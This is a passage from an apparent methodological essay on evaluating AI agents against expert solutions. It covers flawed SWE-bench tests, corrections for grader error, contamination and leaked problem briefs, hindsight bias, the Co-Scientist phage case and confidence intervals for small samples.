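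The agents fell short because some of their designs broke hard constraints. The share of runs that met every hard constraint ranged from 45% for Hy3 to 88% for Grok 4.6, and the other runs got no credit. On a scale where the expert solutions score 1, Grok 4.6 scored 0.87, the best result in the main comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.94 in a different harness. Comparing methods would have missed this weakness, because an agent can follow the expert's method and still break a constraint. Scoring designs by their constraints and cost catches these failures.

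### Tests written around one solution

Software evaluations often replace the human grader with tests, short programs that check how the agent's code behaves. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. Its tests come from the same code changes as the human developers' fixes, so an agent sometimes has to match details of one developer's fix to pass.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the problem description did not mention.

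One test, for instance, imported a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution failed if it called the function something else or did without it. In another case, the developer's change fixed three faults and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. Evaluators who compare written proposals can make the same two mistakes, by making the matching rule too detailed or by leaving a requirement out of the problem statement.

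OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the faulty ones would make up 16% of the set.

Auditing failures can find tests that are too strict, but it is unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because those let bad solutions pass. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by agents, without telling them who or what had written the changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of their objections were about style, but others were that the change broke other code or did not fix the problem. The agents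 had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025.

OpenAI had recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its tests also erred in both directions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that in an audit by the company Datacurve, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. A language model decided which solutions were correct, so these figures include its mistakes.

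### Correcting for grader error

Evaluators can correct a match rate if they know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the grader accepts. Specificity is the share of true misses that the grader rejects. The observed match rate then follows from the true one:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.7, and the agent truly matches the expert in half of the cases. The grader accepts 95% of the true matches (47.5% of all cases) and 30% of the non-matches (another 15%), so the observed match rate is 62.5%.

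With this grader, an agent that never matched the expert would appear to match 30% of the time. The errors also shrink the measured gap between agents. True rates of 20% and 60% would appear as 43% and 69%, reducing a gap of 40 points to 26. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a grader overstates the match rates of weak agents and understates those of very strong ones. For this grader, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true match rate of about 86%.

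Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.625 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.5, the correct answer. But the formula is unreliable with very few cases. It gives 77% for the invented study's four matches out of five, and would give 108% for five matches and −15% for one. Lee and colleagues cut off results at 0% and 100%, but five cases are too few for any formula to give a precise estimate.

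The sensitivity and specificity must also refer to the same unit as the match rate. In the invented study, that unit is a case with five proposals. If errors are independent, a grader who accepts 30% of non-matching proposals would find at least one false match in 83% of cases that contain no true match. The grader's specificity would then be 0.7 per proposal but 0.17 per case.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, evaluators need a calibration set of proposals that trusted experts have already judged carefully. This set may have to be larger than the evaluation itself. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed rate of 30%, getting a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 calibration examples, even with unlimited test cases.

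Trusted experts also make mistakes. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, again without naming the source. The conditions were somewhat artificial because the maintainers had to work without their usual automatic checks, and they accepted only 68% of the changes. To adjust for these rejections, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% became 50%. This is the correction above with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that the maintainers never accepted a bad change, and if they sometimes did, the adjusted scores are too high.

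### Agreement between graders

When there is no trusted answer to check against, evaluators can have two graders judge the same proposals independently and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two graders who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

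A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two graders each judge 100 proposals and agree on 84. If each accepts 50, they would agree on 50% by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and kappa is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. If each instead accepts 90, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa falls to 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11. In the second case, the graders agree that most proposals match but rarely agree on which ones don't.

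Kappa is nearly useless for five cases. If one grader finds four matches and the other finds five, they agree on 80% of the cases, but the agreement expected by chance is also 80%, so kappa is 0. If the second grader finds three of the first grader's four matches and no others, they still disagree on only one case, yet kappa is 0.55. Grading all 25 proposals separately gives a more stable kappa, though proposals for the same case are not independent of one another.

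Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. If two graders both treat any positive-displacement pump as a match, they will agree perfectly and make the same false matches. A low kappa is more informative, because it usually means the rule is unclear. The graders can discuss their disagreements on practice cases and improve the rule's wording. In the evaluation itself, they should record their judgments before any discussion, and a third person can settle the differences.

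### Models as graders

Tomita and colleagues could hardly have rated nearly 25,000 proposals without a model to grade them. A model can also compare 25 proposals with five expert solutions for the cross-case baseline, a total of 125 comparisons, in minutes. But a model makes the same mistakes consistently, so grading more proposals makes the match rate more precise without making it more accurate.

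The usual remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the same proposals and then apply the correction for grader error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when this fails. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. This division multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 1.5 when J is 0.65 and by 10 when J is 0.1.

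A grader's J can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade answers by two smaller models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. On biology questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, and the confidence interval for Gemma 3 included zero. Using one correction for both models can reverse a comparison, and in the biology test it produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction was sometimes less accurate than no correction.

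A model grader's error rates on engineers' proposals may not hold for an agent's proposals. An agent may describe a weak idea more fluently than an engineer would, which may lead the grader to accept it more often. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model under comparison and reporting it with a confidence interval. When J is low, it is often better to distrust all the estimates than to look for another formula.

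## Hindsight and leaked answers

A fair sample of cases and a well-worded matching rule are of little use if the agent already has the answer. The expert solution to a past problem already exists, perhaps in a patent, a drawing archive or an engineer's memory. Contamination means that a case's answer, or most of it, is in the agent's training data or in material the agent can read. The people who write the problem statement, adjust the harness and grade the proposals can also bring the answer into the evaluation.

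A few leaks can transform a small study. Suppose the agent in the invented study matches the expert on 40% of the cases it has never met and on every case whose answer has leaked. Its chance of matching at least four of the five cases then depends heavily on the number of leaks:

| Leaked cases out of five | Chance of at least four matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 64% |
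| 4 | 100% |

### Training data, open files and tuned harnesses

The patents and papers that make convenient cases are also the kind of text that developers train models on. A model can benefit from a patent without reciting it. For example, having learned that a certain complaint about lighting panels tends to appear near a certain kind of coating is enough for it to include that coating among five proposals. Evaluators can ask the model what solution a named project adopted. A correct reply reveals a leak, but a model that replies incorrectly may still produce the answer when it sees the full problem.

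An agent with tools can also find the answer during the run. If it can search the web, the wording of the problem may lead it to the paper that solved it, even if that paper wasn't in the model's training data. Company folders pose the same risk, because a later revision of a drawing, a purchase order for an unusual part or a file called "final_fix" can give the solution away. Evaluators can restore the folder to its state on the day the job opened, block web searches or limit them by date, and log every file and page the agent opens.

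The harness can contain an answer too. Developers often run an agent on a few cases, see where it fails and change its instructions. If the agent failed a case because it overlooked a change of units, they add "always check the units". That is good advice, but the same case no longer tests whether the agent would have thought to check the units without being told.

Tuning inflates the score even when nobody writes in a hint. Suppose an agent's true match rate is 50% and no change to its harness makes any difference. A single version would match the expert solution in at least four of five cases 19% of the time. If the developers try ten versions on the same five cases and keep the best, that version will have at least four matches 87% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Developers can avoid this by tuning on one set of cases and testing on another that they have never run.

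### Cases from before and after a training cutoff

Evaluators often try to rule out memorised answers by using cases that appeared after the model's training data ended. In their 2024 work on TRIZ, a method for inventing, Chen and colleagues collected 37 cases from before April 2023, when GPT-4's training data ended, and 10 from after.

TRIZ starts by describing a problem as a set of contradictions, in which improving one property makes another worse. A stronger bracket, for instance, tends to be heavier. GPT-4 had to list the contradictions in each case. Recall is the share of the published contradictions that the model listed, and precision is the share of the model's contradictions that were published. Some of the instructions used three of the older cases as worked examples, which left 34 for testing.

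| Instructions to GPT-4 | Recall, older cases | Recall, newer cases | Precision, older cases | Precision, newer cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.675 | 0.544 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| Reason step by step | 0.691 | 0.544 | 0.310 | 0.327 |
| Worked examples | 0.245 | 0.288 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| Both | 0.247 | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.383 |

The evidence for contamination is mixed. In the first two rows, recall falls by 0.13 to 0.15 on cases the model cannot have read, which is consistent with contamination. But with worked examples, recall is slightly higher on the newer cases, and precision is higher on them in every row. The two sets also contain different problems, and the newer ones, which come mostly from recent TRIZ conferences, may be harder or easier than the classics. Chen and colleagues used the newer set to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on unfamiliar material, a purpose it suits well, and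 did not present the gap between the sets as a measure of memory.

To measure the effect of memory, evaluators would need a reference group, such as engineers who had seen none of the cases. If the engineers' recall fell from 0.50 on the older cases to 0.40 on the newer ones, the newer cases would be harder by about 0.10, and memory could account for only about 0.05 of GPT-4's drop under step-by-step instructions. With ten newer cases, a difference that small could easily be noise.

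A paper's publication date is also only the latest date its answer could have become public. A design in a June 2023 paper may have appeared in a thesis or a product brochure years earlier.

A cutoff also doesn't help if the evaluators give the models part of the answer. Chen and colleagues' pipe robot appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, but the evaluators gave the models the two TRIZ principles the original engineers had used. TRIZ has 40 principles, which form 780 possible pairs. Choosing a promising pair is a large part of the work, and the models did not have to do it.

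### One brief, written twice

Most leaks through a problem statement, or brief, are harder to spot than a supplied principle, because every sentence in the brief can be true. In an invented example, a factory fan keeps wearing out its motor bearings. When the job opened, the request read:

> The motor on extraction fan 3 has needed new bearings three times in 14 months. Bearings of this type normally last about five years. In those 14 months we changed our grease supplier, moved the fan to a new steel frame, fitted a heavier impeller and replaced the fixed-speed starter with a variable-speed drive. See the maintenance log, vibration records and drawings. Recommend a change that will stop the failures.

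The engineer eventually found that the new drive was sending stray electrical currents through the bearings and damaging their surfaces. Her solution was a grounding ring, which gives the current an easier path from the shaft to the motor's frame. A year later, a colleague who knows this writes up the job for an evaluation:

> Since we fitted a variable-speed drive to extraction fan 3, the motor's bearings have failed three times in 14 months. The worn bearings show evenly spaced ridges. Lubrication, alignment and loads are normal. Recommend a way to protect the bearings.

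The colleague has left out three of the four changes at the factory because they turned out not to matter. An agent that picked one of the four at random would blame the drive 25% of the time, but the drive is the only change the later brief mentions. The ridges are a well-known sign of electrical damage, and the engineer saw them only because she already suspected the drive and cut a bearing open. "Lubrication, alignment and loads are normal" reports the results of her checks. Even the word "protect" is a hint, because it suggests that something external is damaging the bearings.

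An agent that proposes a grounding ring in response to the later brief shows that it knows what ridges on a bearing mean. To reach the same proposal from the original request, it would have to work through four possible causes and ask someone to open a bearing. That investigation requires different abilities and takes up much of an engineer's time, but the later brief already includes its results.

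If the original request is still available, evaluators can run the agent on both the request and the brief and compare the match rates. Otherwise, they can show the brief to an engineer who has never heard of the case and ask which solution the writer seems to have in mind. If the engineer can tell from the wording alone, the brief needs rewriting. Evaluators should also check hard constraints this way. For example, "The repair must not require a new motor" may be a real requirement, or the writer may have added it because the expert's solution happened to satisfy it.

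### What knowing the answer does to a grader

If the agent proposes to "address the electrical interaction between the drive and the motor", a grader who has the grounding ring in mind may read the ring into this proposal and record a match. But the proposal could equally describe an insulated bearing, a filter on the drive's output or a different cable.

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an answer to see it as more obvious or foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened.

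Students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. The figures were 21% and 38% for a Gurkha victory, and 12% and 27% for a stalemate that ended in a peace settlement. The outcome also changed which facts in the passage the students considered relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still too high. Telling a grader to ignore the expert solution is therefore unlikely to stop it from influencing the grade.

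Hindsight bias can make an agent seem more or less capable than it is. It can make a vague proposal look as if it would have led to the expert solution, which raises the match rate. It can also make the expert solution look obvious, so that people dismiss a match that was difficult to achieve.

Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, reports five experiments on it. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision on a scale from −30 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +30 (clearly correct). They tended to rate it higher when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. The students generally agreed that the outcome should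 not affect their ratings.

Graders of engineering proposals usually know that the expert's design worked, and often know that nobody built the alternatives. An agent that recommended checking the fan's new steel frame first might have made a sensible choice on the evidence in the original request, but a grader who knows about the stray currents will be inclined to call it a blunder.

### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

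The best-documented case of an AI system matching an unpublished answer comes from biology. Co-Scientist is a Google system in which several agents built on a language model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In 2024, the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question that their laboratory had already answered but not published. It returned five hypotheses and ranked the laboratory's answer first.

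The question concerned phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. O'Hare compares a phage to a microscopic syringe in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. Its head, or capsid, is packed with DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some pieces of bacterial DNA spread by taking parts from phages. Penadés's group studies one family of these pieces, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs). The group had found almost identical cf-PICIs in different species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage's tail usually fits only one species or even one strain.

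Much of the explanation was already public. Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues had announced the discovery of the cf-PICI family in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023). They showed that a cf-PICI makes its own capsid, packs its own DNA into it and takes only a tail from the phage. When they disabled the phage's tail genes, the cf-PICI stopped spreading. They also found members of the family in distantly related bacteria and offered two explanations. Either cf-PICIs could infect an exceptionally broad range of hosts, or they were very old and had evolved separately within each group of bacteria.

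The unpublished work later appeared as *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025). It began with a cf-PICI in *Klebsiella* bacteria. The phage that activated it had short tails, which do not fit a cf-PICI's capsid, so when the infected cells burst, they released capsids without tails. The researchers mixed these capsids with loose tails from phages that infect a different species, *E. coli*. The capsids and tails joined outside the cell, which He and colleagues call tail piracy, and the type of tail determined which bacteria the combined particle could infect.

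Descriptions of what Co-Scientist received differ. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Google's account in *Nature*, refers to "only minimal background information". According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*, the system had the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Levey, in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, adds web searches, databases and private documents that people submitted by hand. The material included two papers, one of which reported the discovery of cf-PICIs, which fits the 2023 paper. What the introduction said also matters, because the introduction to the 2025 paper states the hypothesis outright. Readers need the exact prompt to judge how much help the system had.

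The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that Penadés was so astonished by the result that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. The company said it did not. He later gave a more measured account to *New Scientist*, saying that all the pieces had already been published separately and the system had put them together. The magazine reported that the system had been given the 2023 paper, and that the group had at first believed cf-PICIs could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it did not make that assumption.

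The hypothesis that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages requires only a small inference from published work. The 2023 paper established that cf-PICIs need only a tail and that they occur in many kinds of bacteria, and biologists already knew that the tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can infect. The wording of the question also narrowed the choice, because asking how cf-PICIs spread across species presupposes that they do, whereas the 2023 paper had left open the possibility that they were simply old.

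*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* says that the hypothesis "precisely matched" the discovery. It gives the hypothesis as cf-PICIs interacting with diverse phage tails to expand their host range. That matches the general mechanism but leaves out the most surprising part of the 2025 paper, that capsids leave the cell without tails and find them outside. The people who reported the match also knew the answer. Penadés and his colleague Tiago Dias da Costa wrote *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) with members of Google's team.

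Still, the result is stronger than the invented study's in two ways. Co-Scientist ranked the right hypothesis first without access to the answer, so it did some of the choosing that the invented study leaves to its reviewer. Gottweis and colleagues also put the question to other language models, and Dolan (2025) reports in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that these did not come up with the hypothesis. If the brief had given the answer away, at least some of them should have found it. The comparison cannot show how hard the step would have been for a biologist, and nobody has reported giving phage specialists outside the group the same papers and the same question. If half of those specialists named borrowed tails, the match would be a sign of competent reading, but it would be much more impressive if none did.

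Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the researchers' ten years is misleading. In 2015 the group began exploring how cf-PICIs work, and that research produced the 2023 paper that gave Co-Scientist the information about the tails. According to the BBC report, the ten years also include the time spent proving the hypothesis, which Co-Scientist did not do. The researchers say that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years, but a system working in 2015 would not have had the 2023 paper. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) repeats the comparison between two days and most of a decade but does not mention the earlier paper.

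The case is good evidence that an AI system in 2024 could read a small specialist literature, draw a correct conclusion that its authors had not published, and prefer it to four alternatives. But it is a single question, and the people who chose it knew it had a good answer.

### New cases and frozen briefs

Unpublished cases are the most direct protection against memorised answers. In February 2026, mathematicians ran a contest called First Proof with ten research problems that they had kept unpublished for this reason. Google DeepMind reports that its agent Aletheia had the best result, solving six in the week allowed. Engineering firms can similarly use jobs whose records have never left the company. However, the cf-PICI papers show that an unpublished answer can be one step away from a published one. For each case, evaluators can list what the public documents already establish and describe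 the step that remains for the agent.

They can also alter old cases so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In a variant of the fan problem, the log might show that the failures began two months before the factory installed the drive, soon after the move to the new frame. An agent that still recommends a grounding ring is relying on the familiar answer instead of the evidence. An engineer should check that the altered facts are consistent and that the new problem has a solution.

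The most thorough approach is to freeze the brief before a solution exists. When a job opens, the firm saves a dated copy of the request and the attached files. The agent works from that copy while the engineers work on the same problem, and the evaluators store its proposals unread until the engineers have finished. The answer cannot be in the training data or the saved files, and nobody could have written it into the brief or tuned the harness to it. However, the evaluators must wait for the engineers, and some jobs will end without a solution but still belong in the results.

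### Blind graders and decoy solutions

Even with a frozen brief, graders eventually learn the expert solution and may read its idea into a vague proposal. Blinding, which hides from graders who or what produced a piece of work, stops them from favouring or punishing an agent for being an agent, but it does not prevent this misreading. To address it, evaluators can have someone who has not seen the expert solution restate each proposal before grading, in a sentence that names the part to change, what the change does and where it goes. "Address the electrical interaction between the drive and the motor" cannot pass this step because it names no part. The grader then compares only the restated versions.

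As another check, the grader can be given a proposal and five possible solutions to the same problem, one the expert's and the others decoys. Without knowing which one the expert chose, the grader says which solution the proposal matches, if any. For the fan, the list might contain the grounding ring, an insulated bearing, a filter on the drive, a different grease and a stiffer frame. The vague electrical proposal fits the first three equally well, so the grader has no reason to pick the ring. A proposal to connect the shaft to the frame with a conductive ring fits only the grounding ring.

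A grader guessing at random among five solutions in each of five cases would pick the expert's in at least four cases only 0.7% of the time. The decoys have to be as detailed and plausible as the expert's solution, or the grader will recognise the expert's by its style. A grader who knows the field well may also work out which solution the expert chose. The same test works for a model grader, which usually has the expert solution in its instructions and could read as generously as a person.

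### Predictions recorded in advance

Fischhoff could measure hindsight because he had a group of students who did not know the outcome. Evaluators can do the same by asking a few engineers who haven't seen the expert solution to read the brief and estimate how likely each of several solutions is to be right. If they give the grounding ring 70%, an agent that proposes it has done what most competent engineers would do. If they give it 5%, the match deserves a closer look for signs of insight or a leak. Without these estimates, everyone judging the result already knows the answer and will tend to find it obvious.

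This is also the best stage for graders to rate the agent's reasoning. They can judge whether a proposal was sensible given the brief and record a score before learning what the expert did and whether it worked. This removes the information that biased Baron and Hershey's students.

Predictions are most informative when nobody yet knows the answer. Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked Co-Scientist for drug targets for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and it proposed three. Peltz picked two others based on published research and tested drugs for all five on lab-grown liver tissue. Dolan reports that drugs for two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced the scarring, one drug for the third was too toxic, and neither of Peltz's picks worked. The experiment did not need a grader to judge whether one text resembled another, and no finished answer existed that could have leaked.

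Even here, part of the answer had already been published. One of the successful drugs was Vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. When Peltz searched more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, he found two that reported testing the drug directly against the condition. Co-Scientist may have found a promising lead that specialists had overlooked, which is useful but different from thinking of the drug unaided.

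## How many cases and how many runs

Suppose the invented study had avoided every problem described so far, with its five cases drawn at random, the matching rule fixed in advance and the answers kept from the agent and the graders. Four matches in five would still leave the agent's match rate very uncertain, because a different draw of five cases, or another run on the same five, could easily have produced two matches or five.

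### What four matches in five support

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method for computing it should produce ranges that contain the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%, over many repeated studies. Most textbooks start with the normal approximation:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed match rate and n is the number of cases. The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far an observed rate tends to fall from the true one. For four matches in five cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/5) = 0.179, so the interval runs from 45% to 115%, even though a match rate can't exceed 100%.

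The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Five results are not many. The Wilson interval, from 1927, copes much better with small numbers. It takes each possible true rate, works out the standard error that this rate would imply, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, the limits are

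[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the invented study, z² is 3.84 and the calculation goes as follows:

- p̂ + z²/2n = 0.8 + 0.384 = 1.184
- z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.96 × √(0.032 + 0.0384) = 0.520
- 1 + z²/n = 1.768
- lower limit = (1.184 − 0.520)/1.768 = 0.38
- upper limit = (1.184 + 0.520)/1.768 = 0.96

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids approximation. Its lower limit, 28%, is the true rate at which an agent would get four or more matches only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit, 99%, is the rate at which an agent would get four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee makes it wider.

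A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each match rate was before the study. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After four matches and one miss, it becomes a Beta(5, 2) distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 36% to 96%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the prior.

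| Method | Four matches in five | Five matches in five |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 45% to 115% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 38% to 96% | 57% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 28% to 99% | 48% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 36% to 96% | 54% to 100% |

The last three methods differ by up to ten points at the lower end, but under all three, the agent may find the expert's solution less than half the time or nearly every time.

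The normal approximation fails when an agent matches every case. With five matches in five, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has no width and the agent's match rate appears to be exactly 100%. But an agent with a true match rate of 48% would match all five cases 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵), which is why the exact lower limit is 48%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then checked how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also gave intervals that were too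 narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as stated at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either of them.

The main simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small samples, which is safer than being too narrow.

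The normal approximation is worse still with five cases. If an agent's true match rate is 80%, its interval contains 80% only when the agent gets two, three or four matches, which happens 67% of the time. The Wilson interval contains 80% when the agent gets three, four or five matches, which happens 94% of the time.

### Ten runs on one case

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested DUCTILE, their approach to using agents for engineering analysis, by running their agent ten times on the load-processing case from GKN Aerospace. The agent passed all ten runs. If its true pass rate on that case is p, the chance of ten passes in a row is p¹⁰. This chance falls to 2.5% when p is 69%, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is 69% to 100%.

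The researchers borrowed their reliability standard from aircraft materials. To qualify a material, engineers must establish with 95% confidence the strength that a given share of specimens, such as 90% or 99%, will exceed. The same standard determines how many times in a row an agent must pass a case.

| Pass rate to establish with 95% confidence | Consecutive passes needed |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 |
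| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend three passes during development and at least ten before deployment, with more for riskier tasks. If all k runs pass, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the pass rate is 0.05^(1/k), which is 37% for three runs and 74% for ten. They defend the low numbers of runs on grounds of cost and because an engineer still reviews every result. They would also repeat the tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools or documents, since the change in effect creates a different agent.

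Repeated runs of one case show how reliable the agent is on that case, but very little about its reliability on others. For example, an agent that always notices a change of units might always overlook a missing load condition.

### Variation between cases and within them

One formula covers both kinds of uncertainty. Give each case its own true match rate, meaning the share of a very large number of runs in which the agent would match. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of the average match rate, which is the square of its standard error. For n cases with m runs each, it is

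variance = (B + W/m) / n

B, the variation between cases, is the variance of their true match rates. W, the variation within cases, is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a case's true match rate. A case that the agent always or never matches adds nothing to W, while one that it matches half the time adds the most. Extra runs reduce only W/m, but extra cases reduce the whole expression.

Consider an invented agent that matches the expert 95% of the time on three-quarters of a firm's cases and 35% of the time on the rest. Its overall match rate is 80%. B is 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675, and W is 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.0925. Evaluators who can afford 50 runs could divide them in several ways:

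| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 26.3 points |
| 5 | 10 | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 5 | 9.3 points |
| 25 | 2 | 6.7 points |
| 50 | 1 | 5.7 points |

With five cases, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 11.6 points. Evaluators who ran five cases ten times each and treated the results as 50 separate cases would report a standard error of 5.7 points, less than half the correct figure.

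The right standard error also depends on the claim. If evaluators only want to know how the agent performs on these particular cases, B drops out, and enough runs can make the estimate as precise as they like. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) illustrates the difference with a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The agent solved 10 tasks in every run, 83 in none and 35 in some. Because so few tasks had mixed results, its total barely changed between two sessions of 512 runs, with 103 successful runs in the first and 97 in the second. The standard error for repeating a session on the same tasks was 1.01 percentage points. Applying the formula to these results gives about 3 points for a new set of 128 similar tasks.

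### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in engineering work with *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*). They ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on each of 85 tasks in each of seven harnesses, for a total of 595 combinations of task and harness. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best and worst of the three runs differed by 15.4 points on average, and by 30 points or more in 105 of the 595 combinations.

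The averages over all 85 tasks varied little between rounds. In the Claude Code harness, the three rounds averaged 52.0, 49.3 and 50.6, and across the seven harnesses the standard deviation of the three averages was between 0.3 and 1.8 points. Independent variation between runs would produce about this much spread. A typical gap of 15.4 points among three runs implies a standard deviation of about 9 points for a single run, and dividing by √85 gives about 1 point for the average.

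Even if the average on these 85 tasks is stable, another 85 could give a different result. Two of the tasks scored 0 in every run, and seven averaged above 90. If the tasks' true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, which seems plausible given this spread, the average for a new set of 85 would have a standard error of at least 3.3 points. With only five tasks, the standard error would be at least 13 points.

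A model's temperature controls how random its choice of text is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to remove the variation between runs, unless the agent will also work at that setting. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it either always succeeds or always fails on a given question. W falls to zero, but B triples to 1/4. The variance with one run per question is the same as before, and extra runs can no longer reduce it. At the original temperature, two runs per question would have cut the variance by a third and four runs by half.

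### When extra runs are worth buying

The earlier table makes one run per case look like the best choice, but it assumes that new cases are free. Han and colleagues paid engineers an average of $4,663 for each task they wrote from scratch, while an average run of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code cost $17.18. With prices like these, the number of runs per case that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

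√[(W/B) × (cost of a case / cost of a run)]

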